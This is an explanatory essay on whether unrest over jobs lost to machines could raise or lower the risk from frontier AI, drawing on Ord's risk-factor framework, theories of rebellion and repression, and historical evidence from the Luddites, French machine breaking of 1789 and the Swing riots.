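# Political unrest from labour-displacing technology and what it could mean for the AI transition

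## How job loss could lead to unrest, and unrest to greater danger from AI

Labour-saving technology is any machine or method that produces the same output with less human work. Since the spinning machines of the 1770s, workers who lost their livelihoods to such technology have sometimes rioted, burned property and broken the machines, though at other times there was almost no unrest. Governments have responded to the unrest with troops, hangings, relief payments and new laws. In *Rage against the Machines*, a study of the English farm riots of the early 1830s, Caprettini and Voth (2020) write that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare so far, but that later generations cannot count on avoiding it.

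Artificial intelligence has revived interest in political unrest over lost jobs, partly because it can do some of the work in many occupations at once and partly because it poses other dangers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, could cause severe harm if people misuse it or developers lose control of it. Safety governance is the set of laws, company rules, tests and agreements meant to prevent such harm. Unrest over lost jobs might weaken that governance, strengthen it or have no effect on it.

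The worry that job loss could make AI more dangerous rests on a chain of four links:

1. A technology displaces workers. They lose their jobs, or most of the income from them, because a machine now does the work.
2. Displacement produces unrest: riots, arson, sabotage, attacks on people and other action outside normal politics. Strikes, lawful protest and voting are separate things.
3. Unrest changes what governments and firms do.
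4. Those changes raise or lower the danger from frontier AI.

Each of the four links in the chain from new technology to greater danger from AI can fail. An employer may use a machine to produce more with the same staff. Displaced workers may find other jobs, vote for a different party or suffer quietly. A government may put down a riot and carry on as before, or it may respond with unemployment pay, which need not affect AI safety. If each link had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold one time in sixteen, though that figure is only an illustration. Later steps can also happen without the earlier ones, since people may riot over losses they only expect, and a government may change its policy to prevent a riot before one starts.

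### Risk factors

Unrest could be a "risk factor", a term the philosopher Toby Ord introduced in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. According to the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, a risk factor is anything that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and a security factor is anything that lowers it. A risk factor need not be capable of causing the catastrophe itself. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord explained that a risk factor can be measured by asking how far total risk would fall if the condition were removed for the coming century.

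contribution of a factor = risk as things stand − risk with the factor removed

Ord put total existential risk over the century at about one in six, and guessed that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut it by a tenth. By these estimates, such wars contribute about a one-in-sixty risk, far more than asteroids do. The figures are one philosopher's judgements rather than measurements, but the same method works with other numbers.

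In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 2 per cent if safety inspections continue and 5 per cent if a government suspends them. In calm times the chance of suspension is 10 per cent, so the overall risk is 2.3 per cent. During unrest ministers are distracted, the chance of suspension rises to 50 per cent, and the risk becomes 3.5 per cent. If the chance of unrest is 40 per cent, total risk is 2.78 per cent. The possibility of unrest has added almost half a percentage point, even though nobody has interfered with an AI system. If unrest instead frightens ministers into protecting the inspections, and the chance of suspension falls to 2 per cent, the risk during unrest is 2.06 per cent. That is lower than in calm times, which makes unrest a security factor. *The Precipice* also allows for conditions that lower risk over part of their range and raise it over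 another part. Unrest could well be one of them, if moderate pressure brings reform and severe disorder stops a state from functioning.

Ord also noted that the contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total. For example, if unrest did its damage mainly by making war more likely, removing war would also remove much of the damage from unrest. Ord further argued that scenarios in which two rare disasters coincide seldom add much risk, since two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance occur together one time in ten thousand. A common, moderate strain on a large risk matters more. Ord put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI this century at about 10 per cent, so a strain that raised it by a tenth would add one percentage point. Ord also warned that people can use the idea of such strains to justify working on almost any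 social problem they already cared about. Showing that unrest has some effect on AI risk is therefore easy but not very informative, while establishing the size and direction of that effect is hard.

### Why people rebel

Researchers have studied the link from displacement to unrest for longer than the other links, and there are five main explanations of why some people with a grievance rebel.

Ted Robert Gurr, a political scientist, argued in *Why Men Rebel* (1970) that violence begins with relative deprivation, a gap between the living conditions people believe they are entitled to and those they think they can get and keep. Young and Leszczynski (2021), in *Ted Gurr Relative Deprivation*, describe Gurr's three versions of this gap: prospects can fall while expectations stay the same, expectations can rise while prospects do not, or both can rise together until prospects stall or drop.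 A weaver who loses his trade to a machine fits the first version, and a graduate who trains for a growing profession that software then takes over fits the third. On this account, the angriest displaced workers will often be those who have fallen furthest below the life they counted on, rather than the poorest, and collective violence becomes more likely when many of them fall together.

Deprivation is too widespread to explain political violence on its own. In *Beyond Misuse*, an article on AI and political violence, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) concedes that hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties and harms it describes, while fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He therefore treats grievance as necessary but not sufficient for such violence. Walker and Smith, in *Fifty Years of Relative Deprivation Research*, note that the concept is a seductive explanation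 after the fact. Some scholars, including Paul Collier, Anke Hoeffler, James Fearon and David Laitin, think greed drives rebellion more than grievance does, according to the encyclopedia entry *Relative Deprivation*.

Economists tend to start from what a rioter stands to lose. Someone who has lost their wage risks much less from a day's absence or an arrest than someone with steady work. Labour-saving technology can encourage unrest in two ways, because it lowers the earnings of displaced workers and raises the profits of owners, which leaves more to seize or bargain over. A failed harvest, by contrast, can leave both sides poorer. Caprettini and Voth connect their work to a model of this kind by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, and to evidence from the Colombian civil war by Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas. On this account, unrest should come where and when paid work disappears, including in slack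 seasons, and ease when work returns. Relief payments that arrive whatever the recipient does may soften a grievance, but they give nobody a reason to stay out of jail unless a conviction would end them.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to decline: leaving for something better (exit) and staying to protest (voice). Displaced workers with other jobs in reach should mostly leave, and those without should be likelier to protest. Caprettini and Voth found tentative support for this in England, where threshing machines were less strongly linked to riots near manufacturing towns. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, likewise argues that limits on exit help bring about collective action. But exit does not always reduce protest. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) explains how mass flight from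 East Germany and mass demonstrations inside it combined to bring down the regime in 1989. A machine that replaces one trade leaves workers others to move to, so the important variable for AI would be how many occupations it enters at once.

In *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), the sociologist Charles Tilly used interests, organisation, mobilisation and opportunity to explain how angry individuals come to act together. He treated repression as one of the conditions that shape opportunity. Workers who share a workshop, a village or a union can act on a grievance, while scattered workers with a worse one may not. Looking back after forty years in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr (2011) accepted that most research supports Tilly's view that organisation is the immediate source of political action. Gurr also withdrew the earlier suggestion that violent protesters are irrational, but complained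 that Tilly never explained how grievances and beliefs shape the organising. The two accounts can be combined, since deprivation affects people's willingness to act and organisation affects their ability to do so. Tilly's part of the explanation suggests that displaced office workers who have never met one another are unlikely to protest together.

A riot in one town can also make a riot in the next more likely. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (2021), traced news of the English riots of 1830–31 through personal and trade networks, and found that local organisers helped the riots to spread. In *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (2022), Aidt and Leon-Ablan estimated that this spreading more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions. For example, if every riot sets off, on average, two-thirds of another,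 one riot leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 and so on, or three in all. Because riots spread, unrest can reach places where machines have displaced few people, and its timing is hard to predict from the number of displaced workers. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the problem to a forest fire, where somebody will always throw a match and what needs explaining is why the forest was dry.

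### Concession and repression

The outcome of unrest depends on how the people in power respond. They can grant concessions, which are benefits or rights meant to calm or prevent unrest, or they can turn to repression, which is the use of troops, police, courts or surveillance to stop protest. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. They argue that the elites faced a credible threat of revolution, and that a promise of anything less than the vote would not have been believed.

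In their model a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can revolt only in some years, and *q* is the chance that any given year is one of them. In a dangerous year the elite can tax itself and pay the poor, but once the danger has passed it has no reason to continue, and the poor know this. Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income, *T* the largest yearly transfer that taxation can deliver, and *β* the weight a person gives to next year's income compared with this year's. The vote secures the transfer permanently, and is worth

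(*y* + *T*) / (1 − *β*).

Payments that last only as long as the threat are worth

(*y* + *T* − *β*(1 − *q*)*T*) / (1 − *β*),

where the subtracted term stands for the transfers that will stop in quiet years. Put in some invented values: *y* = 10, *T* = 4, *β* = 0.9, and a revolution worth 120 to each poor person. The vote is worth 140, so it prevents revolt. If threats are rare (*q* = 0.2), temporary payments are worth only about 111 and the poor revolt unless they get the vote. If threats are frequent (*q* = 0.8), the payments are worth about 133 and the elite can keep its monopoly on power. The odd result is that a passing threat wins lasting rights, while a strong, permanent movement may win only benefits. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

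Their British evidence includes what the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831: "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." He spoke after two decades of disturbances that included machine breaking. They accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too.

A companion paper by Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), *Democratization or repression?*, adds repression to that model, along with uncertainty about how strong the government is. If everyone knew its strength, a moderately strong government could make a small concession and the poor would accept it. When outsiders don't know its strength, the poor may read a small concession as weakness and revolt. The government may therefore avoid small concessions and either crush the protest or concede full democracy. Repression becomes more likely as inequality grows, because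 the rich would then lose more under democracy. Gurr's reading of later research is more encouraging, since it suggests that rebels seldom target governments that respond with reform. Both could be right if reform before a crisis looks less like panic than reform during one. Early reform could be harder with AI if it displaces workers quickly. Veilleux-Lepage argues that retraining, benefits and regulation take years to arrange, so fast displacement may leave people convinced that the lawful channels are closed. This argument is theoretical, and the article does not test it on data.

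### Separating cause from correlation

Caprettini and Voth give three reasons for distrusting a simple comparison of riots in towns with more and fewer machines. Owners may avoid installing machines where they expect trouble, which hides part of the effect. Something else, such as a local slump, may lead to both more machines and more riots. And records of who owned machines are incomplete, which makes any link harder to detect.

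One way round these problems is to use an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. Suppose that a new packing machine runs well only on soft water. Of 100 towns with soft water, 60 install one, compared with 20 of 100 towns with hard water. The soft-water towns have 30 riots in total and the hard-water towns have 10. Riots do not influence which towns have soft water, so if the towns are otherwise alike, the 40 extra machines account for the 20 extra riots, or one riot for every two machines. Caprettini and Voth used the clay content of soil as their instrumental variable because it affected how much wheat farmers grew and therefore whether a threshing machine would be profitable.

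The method fails if the instrument, soft water, affected rioting other than through the machines. If soft water had also attracted dye works that were cutting wages, the estimate would wrongly attribute riots caused by the dye works to the machines. Researchers cannot rule this out completely, but they can check whether soft-water towns already had more riots before the machine existed. Contagion can also bias the estimate. If riots spread from soft-water towns to hard-water ones, the gap between them narrows and the method underestimates how much unrest the machines caused.

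Comparisons of this kind can test whether machines caused riots, and sometimes whether riots changed votes or laws. They cannot yet test whether a change in law makes an AI catastrophe more likely, because there is no record of such catastrophes.

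## Machine breaking in England and France, from the 1770s to 1816

Hand spinning was probably the largest source of work in Britain outside farming until machines replaced it in the decades after 1770. Most spinners were women, who turned wool, cotton or flax into yarn at home and fitted the work around farm jobs and housework. One hand-loom weaver could need yarn from as many as ten spinners, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, worked as spinners. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that up to 20 per cent of women and children did.

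The new machines included the spinning jenny, which spun several threads at once, and Richard Arkwright's water-powered frames. Mechanisation spread from cotton to wool and flax, and output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. The factories replaced few of the lost jobs. By 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find other kinds of work.

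Nobody collected unemployment figures at the time, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about particular places. The writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere. A government survey about poor relief in 1834 received answers from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Among places that appear in both sources, more than 40 per cent had spinning in Young's time. In 1834 none of them reported spinning, and half had only little or irregular work for women. A comparison over sixty years cannot separate the effects of losing spinning from those of other changes in the countryside, but several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

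### The riots of 1779 and the quiet that followed

In 1768 and 1769, crowds of workers around Blackburn and Bolton in Lancashire burned early spinning machines called jennies and pulled down houses that contained them. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, writes that workers soon grudgingly accepted the jennies because the growing cotton trade employed the people the machines displaced.

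Larger, powered machines provoked worse violence in 1779. In a first attack on Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, two people died of gunshot wounds and a third drowned. The crowd later returned and destroyed the mill. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) reports that rioters around Blackburn broke every jenny with more than 24 spindles and every carding engine, a machine that prepares fibres for spinning. They spared the smaller jennies, which suggests that they objected more to factory spinning than to the jenny itself. The riots delayed the adoption of the larger machines in Lancashire. In Somerset, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s.

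After that the spinners' trade disappeared with little further violence. No study has tested the possible reasons against one another, but it may partly be because a family that lost a spinner's wage could gain more from a weaver's. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* shows that cheap factory yarn sharply raised the demand for hand-loom weavers from the 1780s, and their earnings with it. This did not help the many rural households without a loom.

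The loss also came gradually and in small amounts. Humphries and Schneider found in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that spinning paid poorly even before the jenny. Many women combined it with seasonal farm work, so losing the spinning left them idle for part of the year rather than dismissed on a particular day. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that in 1791 jennies had made the spinners at Barnstaple in Devon uneasy but had not yet noticeably affected their trade. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, the machines drove out the less skilled spinners, and the rest had to do more work for the same money.

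A lack of organisation probably also made it harder for the spinners to resist. Schneider's *Stranded spinsters* describes them as almost exclusively women and children working at home with simple equipment. They had no workshop to meet in and no trade society to collect money or call a strike. Women could resist when they were close together. In the French town of Troyes, hundreds of female spinners gathered in 1791 and stopped employers from using jennies. Some protest in English villages may also have gone unrecorded because, as Griffin points out, people seldom wrote down threats and grumbling.

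### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, better-organised textile workers attacked machines in the name of Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who had smashed a stocking frame with a hammer. They became known as Luddites, though they belonged to several trades with different complaints.

The first attacks came during a slump. Britain was at war with Napoleon and from 1807 blockaded ports under French control through its Orders in Council. The United States responded in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships, which deprived Lancashire cotton and Yorkshire wool of an important market. Bad harvests in 1810 and 1811 raised food prices. By May 1812 wheat cost 126 shillings a quarter, twice its average price in the 1790s, according to Navickas's *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. Randall (2006) argues in *'Engines of Mischief'* that these hardships brought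 the quarrel over machinery to the fore but did not make the riots inevitable.

**The framework knitters** of Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames. Most rented their frames and owed the rent even when they had no work. Merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece, and the rates were falling. Investors had bought frames to rent out, which drew extra workers into a declining trade. Some hosiers also used wide frames to make flat cloth, which was cut and sewn into cheap stockings called cut-ups. Women and apprentices could do this work with little training. The wide frame was an old machine, and the knitters had never objected to its use for other goods. They believed that a royal charter from Charles II entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods.

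The knitters began by removing the jack-wires, without which a frame would not work, and leaving them in churches as hostages. On 11 March 1811 a crowd broke 50 or 60 frames in the village of Arnold. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The trouble largely died down, but it returned in November as trade worsened and wide frames spread. The violence eased when hosiers offered better rates, then resumed when many firms ignored the agreement. In this first campaign the knitters broke about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, by Horn's figures. They also asked Parliament to regulate the trade, collecting more than 10,000 signatures within days in April 1812, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July.

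**The croppers** of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by cutting its raised surface smooth with hand shears, and the shearing frame could end their trade by doing this work instead. Old laws restricted some finishing machinery. The croppers defended these laws before parliamentary inquiries in 1803 and 1806, but the large manufacturers got them repealed in 1809. From February 1812, armed men with blackened faces went round the workshops near Huddersfield at night. By early April, most of the small masters who had bought shearing frames had taken them down or seen them smashed. In one workshop, the raiders destroyed a frame that its owner had already dismantled, but left all the hand shears alone.

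The large mills were harder to attack. A crowd of about 300 wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April. A few nights later William Cartwright and a guard of soldiers fought off an assault on his fortified mill at Rawfolds, fatally wounding two of the attackers. Some croppers then tried to kill mill owners. They shot at Cartwright and missed, but killed William Horsfall at the end of April. After that, raids for weapons replaced attacks on mills.

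**The cotton weavers** of Lancashire and Cheshire opposed the power loom, which had only recently become profitable for coarse cloth. In 1808 they had petitioned and gone on strike, winning a 20 per cent pay rise that they soon lost, and manufacturers had refused to limit the new looms. Their attacks in April 1812 merged with food riots and radical politics. At Middleton on 20 April, defenders of Daniel Burton's mill fatally wounded five people. The crowd returned the next day and destroyed Burton's house, and the firm soon gave up its power looms. Only two of the dead at Middleton were cotton workers. The others included miners, a baker and a joiner, which Randall takes as evidence that whole communities joined in, including people the looms did not threaten.

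Fear of the Luddites also affected people they never attacked. Navickas cites the diary of Matthew Tomlinson, a farmer near Wakefield, who wrote in April 1812 that many neighbours had dismantled their threshing machines because of rumours. Tomlinson did not believe that any farm worker nearby was out of work. He kept his own machine running and thought the others' panic would only encourage an attack. On 10 May, somebody burned a threshing machine about six miles away.

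Smaller waves of frame breaking followed in the winter of 1812–13, in 1814 and in 1816. In East Anglia, farm labourers broke machines in 1816, after the war had ended and nearly a third of a million discharged soldiers had come home to look for work.

### Bargaining or resistance to machines

In *The Machine Breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm described such attacks as "collective bargaining by riot". Breaking equipment stopped production, as a strike would, and prevented an employer from bringing in other workers. The machines were not always new or a threat to jobs. Griffin gives the example of striking miners near Newcastle, who in 1789 smashed the pithead gear and pumping engines that had made deep mining possible.

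Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire well. The knitters spared frames whose owners paid the agreed rates, and the level of violence varied with the progress of negotiations. The account fits Yorkshire less well, because no wage agreement would have saved the croppers from the shearing frame. A hosier could end the attacks by paying more, while a mill owner would have had to give up the machine. Even in Nottinghamshire a settlement was fragile, since any hosier who broke it could undercut the rest.

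Hobsbawm thought workers bargained in this way where unions hardly existed, but Randall replies that the croppers had one of the strongest craft unions outside London and that the weavers had recently organised a strike across their region. According to Griffin, Matthew Roberts has since argued that neither unions nor appeals to the law were central in the knitting villages, though Nottingham itself may have been different. Navickas objects that Hobsbawm and his co-author George Rudé dismissed the defence of customary rights as backward-looking.

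Historians have also long disagreed about how revolutionary Luddism was. E. P. Thompson saw it as always close to insurrection, while Malcolm Thomis saw little connection with politics. John Dinwiddy found that industrial and political protest became linked in the north during the later stages, but not in the East Midlands. Reports of an uprising are hard to judge because many came from the authorities' spies, who often contradicted one another.

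### Troops, the Frame Breaking Act and the York hangings

The government sent more soldiers against the Luddites than the force of under 10,000 with which Wellington began his campaign against the French in Spain and Portugal in 1808, a comparison historians have often made. By May 1812 about 7,000 troops were stationed around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. With the local militia, the total was perhaps 35,000, according to an estimate by Robert Reid that Randall cites. General Maitland, who commanded in the north, marched the Manchester troops through the town over three days as a show of strength. Magistrates also ran spies and questioned suspects so harshly that Randall thinks torture probable.

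Frame breaking was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. In February 1812 the home secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to punish it with death, and the bill became law the following month. Hansard records one objection in the Commons debate that the measure might lead to deaths without restraining the offence. Nottingham's town clerk, who opposed the Luddites, warned Ryder that informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. Juries at the next Nottingham assizes convicted five men, who were transported under the old law because they had acted before the new one.

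Randall considers the Act useless for prosecution, but thinks that the threat of hanging, together with extra troops, changed the atmosphere in the Midlands. Their effects are hard to separate because they came at almost the same time. In 1813 a further *Frame Breaking Act* replaced the death penalty with transportation for life or for at least seven years, but in 1817 *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames* restored it.

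The largest executions took place under other laws, since the 1812 Act covered only the knitting and lace trades. A special court sat at York in January 1813 to try the Yorkshire prisoners, and 17 men were hanged there in just over a week. According to Executed Today's *1813*, three were hanged on 8 January for Horsfall's murder, two days after an 11-hour trial, and fourteen on 16 January for the attack on Rawfolds and for raids on houses. The court also convicted men of administering secret oaths, and Luddite Bicentenary's *12th January 1813* (2013) describes their sentencing. Horn counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813, whereas the Luddites and the Swing rioters of 1830 together killed two people.

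Machine breaking had largely stopped by the end of April 1812, so the York hangings cannot explain why the main campaign ended. Better-guarded mills and the arrival of troops are likelier reasons. The hangings may have helped end the arms raids and secret drilling that continued after April. The violence won the Luddites some temporary gains, including higher pay and fewer cut-ups in Nottingham and the removal of shearing frames from many Yorkshire workshops.

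### France in 1789

The main wave of machine breaking in France came a generation earlier, during the Revolution. On 14 July 1789, while Parisians were storming the Bastille, several hundred woollen workers forced their way past royal troops into the manufacturing district of Rouen, in Normandy. They wrecked or burned the English-style spinning machines they found. By the autumn, crowds in and around the city had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those the French had recently bought from Britain or copied from British models.

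The authorities fought back but could not reliably protect manufacturers. The Rouen militia killed five rioters, and courts had six people hanged for a later outbreak in August. In Saint-Étienne, a metalworking centre, a crowd threatened Jacques Sauvade's new machinery for making cutlery and buckles. Sauvade promised to delay the project and handed essential parts to the mayor, but the crowd burned the workshop anyway, and troops arrived too late to save it. Sauvade had spent 5,000 livres and got 1,500 in compensation after two years of asking. In Troyes, a crowd murdered the mayor, whom its placards accused of favouring machines. The town's rulers banned mechanised spinning the day after the riot, although the ban put at least 800 people out of work.

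Horn argues that fear of this "threat from below" led most French textile manufacturers to put off mechanising until after Napoleon took power in 1799. British manufacturers had more confidence in their government. After crowds destroyed his early jennies in Lancashire, James Hargreaves moved to Nottinghamshire, even though that county was well known for attacks on machinery. By 1815 Britain was about a generation ahead of France in technology.

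Machine breaking was probably only part of the reason for that gap. The Revolution also brought economic collapse and more than twenty years of war, which would have discouraged investment even if every jenny had survived. Charles Ballot, an earlier historian of French industry, concluded that workers' hostility had not been a serious obstacle. Horn's best evidence against this is that manufacturers in Troyes told the National Assembly they had stopped investing in machines because rioters so often attacked them. The delay may not have been entirely a loss. According to a review, *The Path Not Taken* (2012), Horn's later book argues that the Revolution was good for French economic development overall.

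### Rivalry between states

Competition with other countries is one explanation for why British governments sided so firmly with the owners of machines. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes this case in *The Technology Trap* (2019), building on work by the economic historian Joel Mokyr. Earlier rulers had often blocked labour-saving machines to keep the peace. By the late eighteenth century, Frey argues, Britain's rulers had come to believe that blocking them would hand trade and power to foreign rivals, and they feared this more than riots.

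After the Lancashire riots of 1779, magistrates meeting at Preston that November resolved that destroying the machines, or banning them by law, would only move them abroad and damage British trade. There was a similar effect within Britain, where resistance in the West Country kept some cloth-finishing machines out until after 1815, and the area lost ground to Yorkshire.

The argument is weaker for 1812. Ryder defended the Frame Breaking Act by calling Luddism "a system bordering almost on insurrection", and another minister, Bathurst, said the peace of the country was worth a few lives. Both were talking about order at home. The Act protected an old machine, and the knitters objected mainly to its use for cheap stockings, so Britain's technical lead was hardly at stake. The same government had also kept up a blockade that lost its textile exporters their American market, which suggests it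 put beating Napoleon ahead of trade.

Other motives explain the government's behaviour at least as well. Manufacturers had lobbied for the repeal of the old woollen laws, and in Lancashire they were coming to dominate the magistrates' bench. The knitters' leader, Gravener Henson, blamed "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning politicians who had learned from Adam Smith to distrust regulation. Events in France had also heightened the fear of revolution.

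France is also hard to explain with this theory. The French government had as much reason as Britain's to fear falling behind, and before 1789 it spent public money on English machines to catch up. Rivalry gave both states a motive to protect machinery, but during the Revolution only Britain had the troops, courts and political stability to do it.

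## The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 and the threshing machine

Threshing means beating harvested grain out of its husks. English farm workers did it by hand with a flail, a hinged stick swung overhead, and it kept many of them employed through the winter, when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth cite an estimate that threshing provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury described a parish with no machines, where threshing in 23 barns employed at least 15 men until May.

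Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until prices fell after about 1810. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Threshing that had taken months now took weeks. Cheap factory yarn had created jobs for weavers, but the threshing machine created no comparable work for the men it displaced, because farmers could run it with horses, women and boys.

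Threshing machines were associated with a larger seasonal rise in unemployment in winter, but made no difference in summer. Caprettini and Voth write that winter unemployment was 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, but their own table of averages puts winter unemployment at 12.8 per cent and summer unemployment at 6.7 per cent. The 5.5 is the average gap between the two seasons, in percentage points. In the appendix to a 2019 version of the paper, they estimate that this gap was about 2 points wider for each recorded machine, which gives the 7.6. These figures cover only 574 parishes and come from a government survey taken after the riots, when rioters had already broken many of the machines.

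### The riots

The unrest began in Kent in August 1830. Farmers, landowners and clergymen received threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented avenger who gave the riots their name. Rioters burned barns and hayricks, extorted money and food, demanded higher wages and attacked the officials who managed poor relief. They also broke threshing machines, sometimes after asking the farmers to destroy them. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, which Caprettini and Voth call the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, but such attacks made up only about one in six recorded incidents.

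Most of the rioting stayed in Kent until the end of October. In November it spread quickly through the grain-growing south-east, the Midlands and East Anglia, and from December it reached the rest of England on a smaller scale. Most rioters were landless labourers whom farmers hired by the day or week. Records of occupation are limited, but about 16 per cent of the arrested people they cover were village craftsmen and traders.

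Local authorities reacted slowly. Some made concessions, and others called for volunteers, but the people they called on sympathised with the rioters and refused to help. A new Whig government took office in November and arrested 2,000 people within a month. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities later commuted. Leon-Ablan and colleagues think the riots ended partly because of this repression, but also because each parish had few targets and the approach of spring brought more farm work.

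Labourers had many grievances besides machines. The harvest had failed in 1829. Enclosure, the conversion of common land to private use, had left many of them with nowhere to keep a cow or a few sheep, so they depended entirely on their wages. Irish immigration put further pressure on earnings, and the poor relief system was struggling. Historians have also pointed to the revolutions of 1830 in France and Belgium, but Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, doubt that the first rioters had heard of the French one, which had taken place only days earlier. They also report that a royal commission looked into the causes in 1834 and attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops.

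Some economic historians have concluded that machinery played little part in the unrest. In a 2018 policy brief, Caprettini and Voth quote an article by Joel Mokyr and colleagues, who thought the role of workers' fears about machines had been "greatly exaggerated" for both Swing and the Luddites. Testing that view required a record of where the machines were, and nobody had compiled one.

### Counting machines and riots

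Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms, from 466 parishes. In July 1829, for example, the *Sherborne Mercury* advertised a farm at Ashprington in Devon whose equipment included a threshing machine. One manufacturer, William Forge, unusually listed his customers and where they lived. Caprettini and Voth added the machines named in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a series of county surveys. For the riots, they used a database that local historians had built from court records and newspapers.

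The combined data cover 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. About 86 per cent had no riots, and about 95 per cent had no recorded threshing machine. Riots occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with one.

Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways that led to riots. To allow for this, Caprettini and Voth estimated an equation of the form

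riots in a parish = *a* + *b* × recorded machines + effects of other local conditions + remainder.

Here *b* is the number of extra riots associated with one more machine, holding constant population density, the share of workers in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distances to the nearest newspaper town and to Elham, the Kent village where they place the first riot. They estimated *b* at 0.39, or 0.35 when they also allowed for differences between regions. Both estimates are large compared with the average of 0.31 riots per parish.

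Some link between machines and riots is inevitable, since rioters could break threshing machines only in parishes that had them. Caprettini and Voth therefore counted attacks on threshing machines separately in the 2019 appendix. Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.1 more of these attacks and almost 0.3 more incidents of other kinds, such as arson and threatening letters. About three-quarters of the additional unrest was not aimed at the machines.

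Parishes that had acquired machines by the 1800s and 1810s had no more arson or machine breaking than others at that time, and a link between the machines and unrest appeared only in the 1820s. This counts against the idea that farmers bought machines because their workers were already causing trouble.

The simple estimate is still open to doubt. Machines and the other measured conditions together account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in riots between parishes. Caprettini and Voth also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to be about 55 per cent as strong as the measured ones to make the result statistically insignificant. They consider this high, partly because the unmeasured differences include all the machines they failed to find, but researchers who use this test usually hope for at least 100 per cent.

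### Clay soil and the larger estimate

Caprettini and Voth's instrumental variable was the share of each parish with heavy, clay-rich soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and Britain's clay soils tended to hold water and were hard to work, so farmers grew more of their wheat on lighter land. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none.

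The instrumental estimate is the effect of heavy soil on riots divided by its effect on machines. The table gives both effects for a parish entirely on heavy soil, compared with an otherwise similar parish with none.

| Estimate | Without regional differences | Allowing for regional differences |
|---|---|---|
| Extra riots per recorded machine, simple estimate | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Effect of heavy soil on recorded machines | −0.034 | −0.033 |
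| Effect of heavy soil on riots | −0.218 | −0.214 |
| Extra riots per recorded machine, instrumental estimate | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The instrumental figure is more than sixteen times the simple one. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to cautious farmers and incomplete records, both of which make the simple figure too low. Farms came up for sale or lease only occasionally, so most machines never appeared in an advertisement. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements recorded a machine in only 36 of them.

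Unrecorded machines make the simple estimate too low because many parishes that seem to have had no machines did have some. They probably also make the instrumental estimate too high. Suppose the records include one machine in nine everywhere, as the 36 parishes in 320 suggest. Heavy soil would then have prevented nine times as many machines as the records show, and the 6.4 riots attributed to one machine would be spread across nine. That is about 0.7 riots per machine, roughly twice the simple estimate. Caprettini and Voth do not make this adjustment, and it is only a rough guide because the parishes where rioters attacked machines may not have been typical.

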